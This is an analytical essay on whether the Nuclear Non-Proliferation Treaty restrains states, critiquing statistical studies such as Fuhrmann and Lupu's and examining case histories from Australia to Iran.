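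In 2016 Mark Bell examined how well this literature holds up. He reran regressions with many combinations of variables, checked whether models built on some cases could predict others, and used a machine-learning method to look for complicated patterns. No variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, welcome these findings. They also report Bell's conclusion that a weak correlation does not prove that a factor has no effect. The same caution applies to the seven studies that found little or no effect from the NPT.

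### How Fuhrmann and Lupu built their test

Fuhrmann and Lupu published their own test in *International Studies Quarterly* under the title *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). It has three steps.

They first estimated each state's preferences about committing to treaties from its record on about 280 treaties, the approach Lupu had used for human rights agreements. This gave them the probability that a given state would ratify the NPT in a given year.

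They then matched country-years (one country in one year) inside the treaty with country-years outside it that had a similar estimated probability of ratification and similar values on the other measured factors.

Finally, they ran a regression on the matched country-years from 1970 to 2000. The table gives their estimates for a state that faces a military threat and can afford a nuclear programme.

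| In a given year | Outside the NPT | Inside the NPT | Outside rate ÷ inside rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing nuclear weapons | 6.65% | 1.14% | 5.8 |
| Having a nuclear weapons programme | 15.00% | 1.42% | 10.6 |

Taken at face value, membership cuts the yearly probability of pursuit by 83 per cent and the probability of having a programme by 91 per cent. These large effects apply to an unusual kind of state. Most NPT members face no comparable threat or could not afford a programme, so both probabilities would be much lower for them and the treaty would have little to prevent.

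### From one year to twenty

A yearly probability of 6.65 per cent sounds small. If it stayed the same for 20 years, and each year were independent of the others, the probability of pursuing a bomb at some point would be

outside: 1 − (1 − 0.0665)²⁰ ≈ 75%

inside: 1 − (1 − 0.0114)²⁰ ≈ 20%

Twenty threatened states would then produce about 15 programmes if they were outside the treaty and 4 if they were inside it. *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts only 17 countries worldwide that have launched nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1930s, so it would be unwise to take the 20-year figures literally.

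The assumption behind the 20-year figures fails in several ways. A programme usually lasts for years, so a state that is pursuing a bomb this year will probably still be pursuing one next year. Threats and leaders change over time. States that look alike in the data also differ in how much they want a bomb, and these differences alone can completely change the figures.

For example, suppose that only one in ten threatened states wants a bomb and the rest never will. Outside the treaty, each state that wants one has a 66.5 per cent chance of starting a programme in any year. In the first year, 6.65 per cent of all threatened states would therefore start one, which matches the estimate. But after 20 years, only the 10 per cent that want a bomb would have started.

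If the same states are inside the treaty, and the yearly chance of starting a programme falls to 11.4 per cent for those that want a bomb, the first-year average across all the states is 1.14 per cent, which again matches the estimate. After 20 years, about 9 per cent of the states will have started a programme. In this invented case, the treaty cuts the first-year rate by 83 per cent but stops almost none of the states that want a bomb. It mainly delays their programmes, which may be valuable but is not what the figures of 75 and 20 per cent suggest.

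### Do other treaties reveal a wish for the bomb?

The test relies on the estimated probability of ratification as a proxy for what governments privately wanted. This probability is a reasonable measure of how readily a state joins treaties. It is much less clear that it also measures interest in nuclear weapons, since few of the 280 or so treaties can have much to do with them. A government can readily join conventions on shipping, refugees and diplomatic immunity and still want nuclear weapons.

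Solingen and Malnight describe a similar problem with trade openness, another common variable. Researchers use it to identify governments whose supporters want to join the world economy, a goal that Solingen's theory links to nuclear restraint. But South Korea's President Park adopted that goal as his strategy in 1964, when the country still traded very little, so its trade openness was a poor guide to his choice.

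Kaplow built a measure closer to the subject, based on which other institutions in the non-proliferation regime a state has joined. But it has the opposite weakness, because joining the NPT may itself lead a state to join those institutions. Matching states on this measure would then remove part of the treaty's effect along with the selection effect.

In Fuhrmann and Lupu's results, states with a higher estimated likelihood of ratifying the NPT were also more likely to proliferate. This suggests that their measure of that likelihood doesn't simply capture a government's distaste for nuclear weapons, which should make a state less likely to proliferate.

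Fuhrmann and Lupu suggest that this may be a sign of self-binding. A government that expects to be tempted to seek nuclear weapons has more reason to bind itself and its successors than one that will never be tempted. If so, the NPT attracted some of the states it could restrain, and selection would make its effect look smaller than it is.

Self-binding could well explain why a tempted state joins the NPT, but it is less clear why temptation would lead the same state to join many unrelated treaties. Kaplow's book *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) offers another explanation for joining. It argues that governments were reluctant to give up the option of nuclear weapons without assurance that others would too, and joined when the treaty seemed to be working. The book illustrates this with Australia's and Switzerland's decisions to ratify. Such a government may be tempted, but it is more concerned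 with restraining its neighbours than itself.

The relationship could also come from the states that stayed out. A state that joins almost every treaty but refuses to join the NPT probably has a specific reason, the obvious one being an interest in nuclear weapons. If a state that joins few treaties stays out, it may just not have got round to ratifying.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. There are 200 states that readily join treaties and 200 that rarely do. In each group, 20 states want a bomb and 180 do not, and the NPT does not change what any of them does.

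| | Ready joiners | Rare joiners |
|---|---|---|
| States with no wish for a bomb that join | 171 of 180 | 72 of 180 |
| States wanting a bomb that join | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Share of members wanting a bomb | 6% | 5% |
| Share of non-members wanting a bomb | 53% | 13% |

Among non-members in the example, states that join readily are four times as likely to want a bomb as states that rarely join. A researcher would therefore find, as Fuhrmann and Lupu did, that a higher estimated probability of ratification is associated with more proliferation, even though no state in the example uses the treaty to bind itself.

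Matching makes the estimate worse here. It pairs members with non-members that were equally likely to join treaties, but among states that readily join treaties, non-members are nearly ten times as likely as members to want a bomb. The researcher would therefore credit the treaty with a larger reduction than Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated for the pursuit of nuclear weapons, even though the treaty had no effect.

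Real states surely differ less neatly than those in the example, and Fuhrmann and Lupu also matched states on measured factors that capture some of the desire for a bomb. But the example explains their odd result at least as well as self-binding does, and it implies that their estimate is too high. The odd result should therefore not count as evidence that states joined the treaty to restrain themselves.

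### How strong would a hidden wish have to be?

Fuhrmann and Lupu knew that their measure was imperfect, so they ran the Rosenbaum sensitivity test used in other matching studies. An unmeasured variable would have to change a state's odds of joining by a factor of 3.4 in one case and 6.7 in the other to overturn their results. Bressler calls the required hidden bias "quite large".

These effects look larger as odds than as probabilities. If a state that does not want a bomb has a 95 per cent chance of joining the NPT, its odds of joining are 19 to 1. If wanting a bomb divided those odds by 3.4, the state's chance of joining would still be 85 per cent. If it divided them by 6.7, the chance would be 74 per cent.

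A government planning to build nuclear weapons could plausibly be 10 or 20 percentage points less likely to promise never to do so. In the invented example, wanting the bomb lowers the ready joiners' chance of joining from 95 to 50 per cent. The hidden factor's effect must be additional to everything the matching already took into account, so a large effect is less likely. But sceptics say this factor decides who joins, so its effect could still plausibly be large.

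The worst case that a Rosenbaum bound considers is close to the one that critics of the NPT describe. The bound allows for a hidden factor that affects who joins and also almost determines the outcome. Most hidden factors have a weaker effect on the outcome, so the bound is sometimes too pessimistic. But a wish for the bomb comes close to determining it, since a government that doesn't want one is very unlikely to start a programme.

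The usual form of the test also treats the matched pairs as independent. Country-years are not independent, because a country that stays out of the treaty for ten years supplies ten of them. If the same few countries appear in many of the pairs, the result is less certain than the bounds imply.

### How many programmes are behind the estimate?

About 150 states over 31 years give more than 4,000 country-years, but very few of those years contain a nuclear programme. Of Bleek's 17 countries, 10 went on to acquire deliverable weapons. The five that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states had all done so before the treaty existed. Some of the other 12 countries also started their programmes before it entered into force, so fewer than 12 could have started afterwards.

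With so few programmes, reclassifying one or two can change the result. Suppose that non-members started 6 programmes in 90 country-years and members started 2 in 175. The yearly rates would be 6.7 and 1.1 per cent, close to Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures for pursuit. If historians then found that two of the six had started just after ratification, not just before, the rates would be 4.4 and 2.3 per cent. Non-members would then be about twice as likely as members to start a programme, instead of nearly six times as likely.

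Such revisions are quite possible because dating the start of a programme is partly a matter of judgement. Researchers usually distinguish between exploring, pursuing and acquiring nuclear weapons. A secret study group might count as exploration and a decision to build a plutonium plant as pursuit, but a government may start building the plant without having decided what it is for.

To reduce these disagreements, Bleek's paper gives the reasons for each coding, lists plausible alternatives and notes where other researchers differ. By his count, 31 countries explored a nuclear weapons programme or went further, and nearly half of them never launched one. Summaries of the paper differ on the number that did. The Belfer Center's gives 17, while one from the James Martin Center, which also published the paper, gives 16.

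When Fuhrmann and Lupu used Jo and Gartzke's coding of nuclear programmes, the regression coefficient on NPT membership was much smaller, which means a weaker estimated effect. In a logit model, halving the coefficient implied by the main pursuit figures would raise a member's estimated yearly probability of pursuit from 1.1 per cent to about 2.8 per cent. The disagreement between datasets therefore adds uncertainty about the treaty's effect that the confidence interval around any single estimate does not include.

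Secrecy may also distort the comparison. A member that starts a weapons programme breaks the treaty, so it has more reason to hide the programme than a non-member does. An undiscovered programme counts as compliance in the data, which would make the NPT look more effective than it is. But inspectors examine members more closely, so researchers may know more about members' programmes than about those elsewhere. That would bias the comparison in the opposite direction, and nobody can say which error is larger.

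### Other things that changed when states joined

Matching compares states as they were in particular years, but conditions also change from year to year. By 2000 only Cuba, India, Israel and Pakistan were outside the NPT, and all but Cuba had nuclear weapons. Reasonable matches for members in the late 1990s would therefore have to come mostly from earlier years, when many more states had yet to join.

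Meanwhile, getting a bomb had become harder for everyone. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group and agreed on a list of export controls. The United States passed a stricter export law in 1978. If most non-member years come before these changes and most member years come after, a comparison of the two will overstate the treaty's effect, because the export controls will account for some of the difference.

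Kaplow's *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024) offers further evidence that the period matters. It fits statistical models to one period at a time and tests how well they predict proliferation in others. The results suggest that the causes of proliferation have shifted since 1945. An estimate for 1970 to 2000 may therefore be a poor guide to the NPT's effect now, even if it was right for those years. That estimate also omits later events, including North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty and its first nuclear test.

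Great-power pressure could also be mistaken for an effect of the treaty. Suppose the United States tells an ally to end its nuclear work and ratify the NPT, or lose American protection, and the ally does both. In the data, it appears as a state that joined the treaty and then had no programme, although the threat might have ended the programme without any treaty. Controlling for alliances would not solve this, because most allies never receive such a threat. Article VIII raised the same problem, since a government's decision to liberalise could explain both its signature and its later conduct.

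Stephen Herzog, a former American arms control official, raised a related objection in a memo for the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Seminar* (2019). He called Fuhrmann and Lupu's results only correlational and criticised the pair for ignoring the difference between signing and ratifying, which can be years apart. In his view, a government signs to signal its intentions to allies and adversaries, but ratifies only when its region is stable and it has protection against serious threats.

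If Herzog is right, ratification is a sign that a state has become safer, and a safer state has less use for a bomb. A study based on ratification would then credit the treaty with restraint that came from better security. But such a study also counts a state that has signed and not yet ratified as an outsider, even though the treaty may already be restraining it, and that would make the NPT's effect look too small. His criticism is a good reason to distrust the estimate, but we can't tell from it whether the estimate is too high or too low.

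Membership may also push some states towards the bomb. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) examines the technical aid that the IAEA has given since 1972 as part of the bargain behind the non-proliferation regime. States that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the processes that make and handle reactor fuel, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Some of these states may have asked for help because they already wanted a bomb, so this finding also has a selection problem. If the aid did contribute, an inducement meant to bring states into the bargain partly offset the treaty's restraint, and Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate would show only the net effect.

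### Comparing members with one another

A study can avoid the shortage of non-members suitable for comparison by examining only members. In *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, Kaplow (2014) asks why the same members comply at some times and not at others. He starts from the idea that each state will keep its promise only if enough other states keep theirs. One government may require nearly universal compliance, while another would tolerate several violators.

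Governments do not know exactly how many others are cheating, so they estimate compliance from past behaviour. Suppose a government will comply only if it expects at least 90 per cent of members to comply. It complies while its estimate is 95 per cent, but starts to cheat if new violations lower the estimate to 85 per cent, even if its own wish for a bomb has not changed. Kaplow tested this on data from 1968 to 2010 and found that members were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons when there had been more violations recently.

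This is a problem for the purest version of the sceptics' case, in which members stayed non-nuclear only because they had no interest in the bomb. If that were so, other states' violations should make no difference to them. It is less clear that violations have their effect through the treaty. A government whose neighbour starts a nuclear programme has a reason to want its own, whether or not either has signed the treaty. Members' programmes are also so few that each one serves both as a violation that might influence others and as an outcome to explain.

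Kaplow's theory also poses a problem for Fuhrmann and Lupu's method. Regressions and matching usually assume that each state's choice is independent of other states' choices, but Solingen and Malnight object that observations in this field are not independent across time or space. If one state's programme can prompt another state to start its own, there have been even fewer independent tests of the NPT than Bleek's count suggests.

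### Can statistics settle the question?

Bressler thinks Fuhrmann and Lupu have given the most credible statistical answer so far. If the bias from unmeasured factors is limited, he writes, their results are strong evidence that the NPT greatly reduced proliferation. But governments conceal any wish for a bomb, so he doubts that anyone can show the bias is limited. A larger dataset would still lack a measure of that wish, so he suspects the question is fundamentally unidentified.

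He leaves open the possibility of an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a state joins but has no other connection with its nuclear plans. A constitutional rule that two-thirds of parliament must approve treaties might qualify, since it could keep some states outside the NPT for years, almost as if by lottery. But the comparison would show the treaty's effect only on states whose membership depended on the rule, and unless several of them also wanted a bomb, there would be almost no programmes to compare. Such rules may also be more common in stable democracies, and stable democracy could affect nuclear plans in other ways.

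Bressler's doubt applies most strongly to the size of the effect. The statistics somewhat weaken the claim that the NPT only screens its members, because anyone who makes that claim must now defend the plausible assumption that a hidden wish for the bomb strongly influenced which of two similar states joined. But they give little support to a precise figure such as an 83 per cent reduction, which depends on a doubtful measure of preferences, one of several codings and perhaps a dozen programmes.

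As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Fuhrmann and Lupu's test using newer codings or data from after 2000. A replication could test whether the result holds with Bleek's alternative dates, but it could not show what governments wanted. Bressler recommends studying their aims through detailed histories of individual countries, where letters, minutes and budgets may record what a government intended before it joined.

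## Case histories of states that had considered nuclear weapons

Several governments have opened their files from the 1950s and 1960s, when officials wrote quite freely about nuclear weapons. The files show that Australia, now a prominent campaigner against nuclear weapons, once asked Britain to supply them.

### What a case would have to show

To count as evidence of constraint, a history has to show more than abstention.

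A case history should show that the government was seriously interested in nuclear weapons before it joined the treaty. A plan supported by only a few officers is weak evidence, because armed forces plan for almost everything. Cabinet decisions and funding are stronger evidence.

A case history should also show that the state changed course because of the treaty, rather than because of an ally's pressure, the expense, or a new government with different aims. The best evidence would be a private minute in which ministers reject an option because the treaty forbids it or because inspectors would discover it.

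For a case to count as evidence that the treaty restrained a state, the state should also have held back when the temptation to build nuclear weapons returned, for instance after a rival's nuclear test or an ally's withdrawal. As in the invented model of three states, restraint can be seen only when the temptation rises, so a quiet decade after ratification is almost no evidence of whether the treaty restrains the state.

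These conditions are hard to meet, and a case that fails one does not prove that the treaty had no effect. A member that starts a secret programme has clearly not shown restraint, but the need for secrecy may have delayed the programme by years.

### How many members the objection covers

Bleek lists 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme. They include the five nuclear-weapon states and three countries that never joined the treaty (India, Israel and Pakistan). Excluding these eight leaves at most 23 of the 186 members that joined as non-nuclear states, or about 12 per cent. Müller and Schmidt (2010), in *The Little Known Story of De-Proliferation*, count 36 states with nuclear weapons activities, and excluding the same eight leaves 28 members, or 15 per cent. Bleek lists 17 countries that went further and launched programmes. Nine of them joined as non-nuclear members, about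 5 per cent of the 186.

On these counts, the sceptics' objection applies to 85 to 88 per cent of the non-nuclear members. Neither list records these states as having considered a bomb, so their compliance is very little evidence of whether the treaty restrains states. The dispute is about the other two dozen or so states.

But the objection applies much less to the states that mattered most, those that could have built a bomb. Potter writes that most countries with peaceful nuclear energy programmes seriously considered a military one at some point, so their restraint needs explaining. The idea of a treaty may also be why some of the remaining members weren't interested. Müller and Schmidt argue that states which became independent after the UN called for a treaty in 1961 saw being non-nuclear as the mark of a "good citizen". Poverty would explain much of this too, since few of the new states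 could have afforded a weapons programme.

The timing of abandoned programmes complicates the case that the NPT restrained states. Müller and Schmidt find that the share of states with nuclear weapons activities fell after 1960, well before the treaty opened for signature. Part of the fall came from growth in the number of states. The United Nations had 99 members at the end of 1960 and 154 in 1980, so 15 states with such activities would have gone from 15 per cent of the membership to 10 per cent even if none had stopped. But some of the older states did begin to stop in the 1960s. Ratification cannot have caused decisions that came before it, although the expectation of a treaty might have.

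The counts also depend on definitions. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which builds on Bleek's data, counts a country as considering nuclear weapons if its leaders explore whether getting them is possible and desirable, and as pursuing them if it has an active programme to acquire them or to be able to build them at short notice. Jo and Gartzke code Australia as never having had a weapons programme. A study that uses their data will therefore show no change when Australia joined the treaty, although Australian ministers had argued about a bomb for years.

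### Australia

Walsh (1997), in *Surprise Down Under*, reconstructed that argument from declassified Australian and British files. In November 1956 Australia's Defence Committee recommended asking Britain for low-yield nuclear weapons that Australia would hold itself. Prime Minister Robert Menzies had little enthusiasm for the idea, but the head of the air force pursued it directly with his British counterpart, probably without telling Menzies.

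A different arms control treaty, a proposed ban on nuclear tests, prompted the next request. In 1961 Britain wanted to offer listening posts in Australia as part of the ban. In return, Menzies asked for access to British weapons if other countries in the region acquired the bomb. He let the matter drop after the Soviet Union resumed testing that September and the ban seemed to have failed. The prospect of a treaty had briefly made Australia keener on nuclear weapons, because ministers thought they were about to lose the option. A comparison based on ratification dates would miss an effect like this.

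John Gorton, who became prime minister in January 1968, wanted more than a promise from Britain. Officials estimated that within a decade Australia could have a programme producing 30 fission weapons a year for 144 million Australian dollars, which Hymans (2000), in *Isotopes and Identity*, calls affordable. The government also planned a power reactor at Jervis Bay that could have made plutonium. Gorton long denied that the reactor had anything to do with weapons and admitted the connection only in 1999.

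The NPT came during this period and divided the Australian government. The University of Newcastle's *Australian attitudes to Nuclear weapons* (2013), an introduction to a volume of official documents, describes the Department of External Affairs leading the case for the treaty while other agencies wanted a nuclear capability. The treaty's opponents took it seriously. American officials who visited in 1968 found the Australians "very interested in just how far they could go" under it. Two years earlier, the cabinet had hesitated to let international inspectors into the country's research reactors, and agreed only after defence officials assured it that inspections would not directly affect a weapons programme.

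This is some of the best evidence in the Australian case, because these people had no reason to exaggerate the treaty's force. If they had thought it would not restrain Australia, they could have signed at once and carried on as before.

Instead, Gorton signed in February 1970 with as little commitment as possible. The treaty had not yet entered into force, and a state that signed before it did was not bound until it ratified. Walsh thinks this loophole may have attracted Gorton, and that Japan's signature a week earlier and West Germany's before it helped the treaty's supporters in cabinet. Nuclear work continued after the signature. Between July 1971 and February 1972, after Gorton had lost office, an Australian team visited a French plant that enriched uranium for weapons three times. The head of Australia's Atomic Energy Commission, Philip Baxter, calculated in his notes how many bombs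 such a plant could supply.

A change of government explains Australia's eventual retreat much better than pressure from an ally or cost. Hymans finds that President Nixon did not push hard for a signature, and cost is a weak explanation if the estimates were right. Gorton's successor, William McMahon, shelved the Jervis Bay reactor and cited both the NPT and the expense, but he had opposed Gorton's policy all along and had privately asked the Americans to intervene against it. The Labor Party was already committed to the treaty when it won the election of December 1972. It ratified within weeks and cancelled the reactor for good. Australia joined once a government that did not want a bomb was in charge, which is what screening predicts.

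Walsh and Hymans explain this differently. Walsh sees a contest between ministries, in which the armed forces and the atomic energy agency opposed External Affairs and the Treasury, and changes of leader helped decide the outcome. Hymans looks at how leaders saw their country. In his account, Gorton and Baxter feared Asian communism and believed that Australia could face it alone. The Vietnam War discredited that outlook, and Labor brought in an equally confident nationalism that no longer rested on fear of China. Neither treats the treaty as the main cause, though Walsh's account allows it a larger role because it forced a decision that ministers might otherwise have put off for years.

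China's nuclear test in 1964 had led Australia's cabinet to order a study of an Australian bomb within a year, but when India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the Labor government kept to its policy. The Liberals returned to power the next year under Malcolm Fraser, a former defence minister. Some of the party's leaders had talked about keeping a nuclear option, yet Fraser's government stayed in the treaty. It had inherited the promise, much like the new governments that Grieco and colleagues studied under Article VIII.

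The treaty could explain why Australia reacted differently to the Chinese test in 1964 and the Indian test in 1974. Australians may also never have feared India as they had feared China, so the Indian test may have tempted them little. However, their security was not obviously improving. Walsh notes that Australia tried hardest to get weapons between 1956 and 1961, when it was safest, and renounced them as its position grew more uncertain. That fits badly with Herzog's suggestion that governments ratify when their region is stable.

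### Switzerland and Sweden

The Swiss government declared in 1958 that its army needed nuclear weapons to defend the country's neutrality. Voters rejected a ban on such weapons in 1962 and, a year later, a proposal to require a referendum before the army could acquire them. Switzerland signed the NPT in 1969 but did not ratify it until 1977. It had clearly been interested in nuclear weapons before the treaty, and the delay in ratifying suggests that the government thought it was giving something up.

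Kaplow (2022) uses archival documents in *Membership*, a chapter of *Signing Away the Bomb*, to support the book's argument that governments that had considered nuclear weapons wanted assurance that others would comply. He thinks this explains the pattern of joining over time better than American pressure does. If he is right, the treaty did influence Switzerland, though the expected conduct of other states mattered more than any penalty for breaking the rules.

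A competing explanation is that Switzerland had already lost the opportunity or the desire to build nuclear weapons. In 1964 a scandal over the cost of new Mirage fighters, which could have carried nuclear bombs, damaged the armed forces' standing and made an expensive weapons project hard to imagine. An experimental Swiss reactor had a serious accident in January 1969. The country's power stations also relied on foreign nuclear suppliers, which were tightening their conditions in the 1970s, so ratifying the treaty had a practical benefit.

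A Swiss government committee on nuclear weapons questions continued to exist until 1988, eleven years after ratification, which doesn't fit the idea that Switzerland had simply lost interest. The committee may have been keeping alive an option that the treaty prevented anyone from using, or it may be that nobody had bothered to abolish it. Its minutes and budget would be better evidence of Swiss intentions than the fact that it existed.

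Sweden had a far more advanced project. In a 1957 estimate that Potter quotes, American intelligence analysts expected Sweden to produce its first weapons in about 1961. Swedish scientists had been working on nuclear weapons since 1945, but the governing Social Democrats were divided, and at the end of the 1950s they postponed a decision while research continued. By the mid-1960s many officers had turned against a bomb because it would have taken money from aircraft and other conventional forces. Sweden signed the NPT in August 1968, soon after its parliament had decided against nuclear weapons, and ratified it in 1970.

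This sequence favours the sceptics, because the army and the politicians had mostly made up their minds before Sweden signed. A defender of the treaty can reply that Sweden had been helping to shape a rule of this kind for years. In 1961 its foreign minister, Östen Undén, proposed a club of states that would renounce nuclear weapons, and Sweden later sat on the committee in Geneva that negotiated the NPT. The prospect of an agreement must have made abstention look safer. But the budget would have been just as tight if the negotiations had failed, and it is hard to believe that Sweden would have gone back to building a bomb. Sweden has not since faced a temptation strong enough to show whether the treaty was holding it back.

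Argentina and Brazil are clearer examples of screening. Adam Scheinman (2021) notes that they gave up their presumed weapons programmes after moving from military to civilian rule. Argentina joined the NPT only in 1995, and Brazil in 1998.

### South Korea

South Korea is a better example of a state that the treaty may have constrained, because it joined while it still wanted a bomb. President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States had withdrawn one of its two divisions from the country. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, when it was trying to buy a reprocessing plant from France and a reactor from Canada, which insisted on ratification.

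Solingen counts South Korea among the states that chose to stay non-nuclear before they ratified the treaty, but the Americans were still unsure two years after South Korea ratified. *Atomic Assurance*, Alexander Lanoszka's book on alliances and proliferation, opens in mid-1977 with the American ambassador in Seoul meeting officials and scientists to discuss, among other things, how to keep South Korea from nuclear weapons work. One nuclear scientist proposed a solution that depended on what the United States was willing to offer.

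South Korea's alliance with the United States is the obvious rival explanation throughout. Washington had got the French plant cancelled by threatening to reconsider its support, and Park's government depended on American troops. It is hard to find a moment when the treaty's requirements and American demands conflicted. The treaty's one clear effect was to give Canada a standard condition for selling a reactor, which brought South Korea's nuclear facilities under inspection.

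Inspection mattered later, after South Korea accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol. In 2004, the government disclosed that its scientists had enriched about a fifth of a gram of uranium in 2000, some of it close to weapons grade, and had separated a little plutonium in 1982. The amounts were tiny, and the government said it had not authorised the work. But it had to explain the experiments in public, and the laboratories stopped them.

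Few NPT members have since had stronger reasons to want nuclear weapons than South Korea. North Korea has tested nuclear weapons six times, and in several polls around 70 per cent of South Koreans have said they want their own. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that the country might have to build them. Three months later South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT, in a declaration that also gave it a larger say in American nuclear planning. South Korea held back when it was tempted again, but this bargain with the United States would explain its restraint as well as the treaty would.

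Potter summarises a set of country studies that suggest a more modest role for the treaty. The studies found that in South Korea, Japan and Turkey it worked indirectly, by strengthening officials who already opposed a bomb. Such officials can argue that their country has promised not to build one and would lose its nuclear suppliers if it did. These arguments could decide a close debate within a government, but they would rarely be what started the debate.

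### Members that broke the rules

Some governments joined the treaty and sought nuclear weapons anyway. Besides North Korea, the clearest cases include these three.

| Member | Ratified | Secret work | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1969 | Uranium enrichment and bomb design | Inspections after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War |
| Romania | 1970 | Separation of about a tenth of a gram of plutonium in 1985 | Disclosure in 1992 by the government that followed Nicolae Ceaușescu's |
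| Libya | 1975 | Enrichment equipment and a bomb design, bought from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan | Western intelligence work, then Libya's own announcement in December 2003 |

If the NPT had screened out every state that would later seek nuclear weapons, Libya, Iraq and Romania would not have been members. Libya is the most direct failure of screening, because Muammar Gaddafi was already in power when it ratified the treaty and had reportedly tried to buy a bomb from China a few years before. Iraq and Romania are less clear cases, because they ratified before their main weapons work began and may have intended to comply at the time. Screening happens only when a state joins, so it cannot exclude a government that changes its mind later.

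Routine inspection uncovered none of the three programmes, which was a serious failure, but it may still have slowed them down. During the 1980s Iraq spent heavily on its own enrichment plants, which produced very little, while highly enriched fuel for its research reactors sat under IAEA safeguards. Taking that fuel would have been much quicker, but inspectors counted it regularly and would have noticed. Iraq decided to take it only after invading Kuwait in August 1990, when it had little goodwill left to lose, and war began before it could finish. The inspectors seem to have protected the material they could see but had almost no effect on the rest.

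Membership also helped Iraq, because its good standing under the treaty made it easier for France to justify selling it a large research reactor. Israel thought the reactor dangerous enough to bomb in 1981. Without the treaty, Iraq would have faced fewer legal obstacles but perhaps also fewer willing suppliers, and it is not obvious which would have mattered more.

Potter reports a finding by Bleek that bears on all three cases. Signing the NPT made no difference to whether a state started a weapons programme, but members that started one were less likely to finish. This could well be an effect of the treaty, because members have to hide a programme and hiding it is expensive. But the states that cheated may also have been less able to build a weapon in the first place. Libya, for example, bought centrifuge parts that it could not assemble into a working plant, and it would probably have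 struggled outside the treaty too.

The clearest benefits of membership came after violations were exposed. Romania's new government invited the IAEA to inspect what its predecessor had done, and the agency reported the breach to the Security Council. In Libya, inspectors helped verify that the programme had ended. A state outside the treaty can also disarm, but it has no existing legal standard against which to admit a violation and no obligation to let anyone check.

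Libya's decision to stop is harder to credit to the treaty. Gaddafi wanted relief from sanctions and opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, the month they invaded Iraq. That October, authorities seized a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya faced a real threat of punishment, but the treaty was only part of the reason for that threat.

### Iran

Iran was still a party to the NPT in late November 2026, with the withdrawal bills pending. Relations with the inspectors had broken down the year before. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in later that month, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. The IAEA estimated that before the attacks Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for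 roughly ten bombs if enriched further. By November 2025 the agency said it had lost track of the material.

Iran's case shows how close to a bomb a treaty member can get. The treaty sets no limit on enrichment for peaceful purposes, so enriching to 60 per cent was not in itself a violation. Decades earlier, American officials had warned that countries could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" under the NPT, then withdraw and quickly acquire weapons, according to declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. The outside world knew how far Iran had got largely because inspectors were there to measure it.

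It is unclear whether the treaty ever restrained Iran. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. An exiled opposition group had revealed a secret enrichment plant in August 2002, and IAEA inspectors visited it in February 2003. Iranian officials would have had reason to stop the weapons work if they feared being caught breaking the treaty, but also if they feared the United States would overthrow their government as it had just overthrown Iraq's. The two pressures came within weeks of each other, as they did in Libya.

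An Iranian withdrawal would not settle the question either. It might suggest that the treaty had been restraining Iran, since a government has little reason to leave an agreement that doesn't limit what it can do. But Iran could also leave to protest the attacks, or threaten to leave in order to bargain. Even if it then built a bomb, nobody would know whether it would have built one sooner outside the treaty.

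### Weaknesses of the method

Researchers tend to study countries with a good story and open archives. Australia, Sweden and Switzerland are stable democracies that eventually released their files. Iraq's files became available because it lost a war. Many of the other states on Bleek's list have published much less, and a government that still values the option of building nuclear weapons has strong reason to publish nothing. The best-documented cases may therefore be the ones where governments most completely lost interest in nuclear weapons.

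Documents can also conceal a motive. Gorton and Baxter promoted the Jervis Bay reactor as a source of electricity and a boost to national industry. According to Hymans, Baxter was the only scientist who knew what Gorton really wanted, so the other scientists assessed the bids on technical and economic grounds. A historian who found only their reports would conclude that Australia was planning an ordinary power station.

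Officials sometimes cite a treaty to justify a decision they have already made. McMahon, for example, could say that the NPT ruled out the reactor instead of admitting that he had never liked his predecessor's idea. Private papers written before a decision are therefore better evidence of a treaty's influence than speeches made afterward. Complaints about the treaty from people who wanted the bomb are also more informative than praise from people who did not.

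It would also be a mistake to conclude that the NPT had no effect. The political scientist Lawrence Scheinman, whom Potter quotes, found in 1990 that in virtually every case something other than the NPT could explain a government's decision. That is true of all the cases here. But a decision can have several causes, and the treaty may have been decisive even where cost or an ally seems a sufficient reason. If the treaty worked well enough, officials would have stopped proposing a bomb at all, and there would be no record of them discussing one.

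## Effects that a comparison of members with non-members misses

A government that never discussed a bomb may not have wanted one, or it may have dropped the idea early because it foresaw how an ally would react or because its neighbours had promised not to build one. The sceptics assume that states either want nuclear weapons or don't before the treaty affects them. If pressure, rewards and the treaty help to shape what states want, some that look uninterested may have given up the option because the consequences had become too serious or a bomb no longer seemed necessary. The treaty may even have influenced states that never joined it.

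### Sanctions that appear to fail

American sanctions have rarely succeeded against nuclear programmes already under way. In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), the political scientist Nicholas Miller finds that they worked in only three of 22 cases, or 14 per cent. In a roundtable on the book, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) list South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea among the failures.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that an effective threat of sanctions would produce this sort of record. Leaders consider the risk of sanctions before they start a nuclear weapons programme, and those who depend on the United States for trade, aid or protection don't start because they have a lot to lose. The United States therefore ends up punishing mostly leaders who have little to lose.

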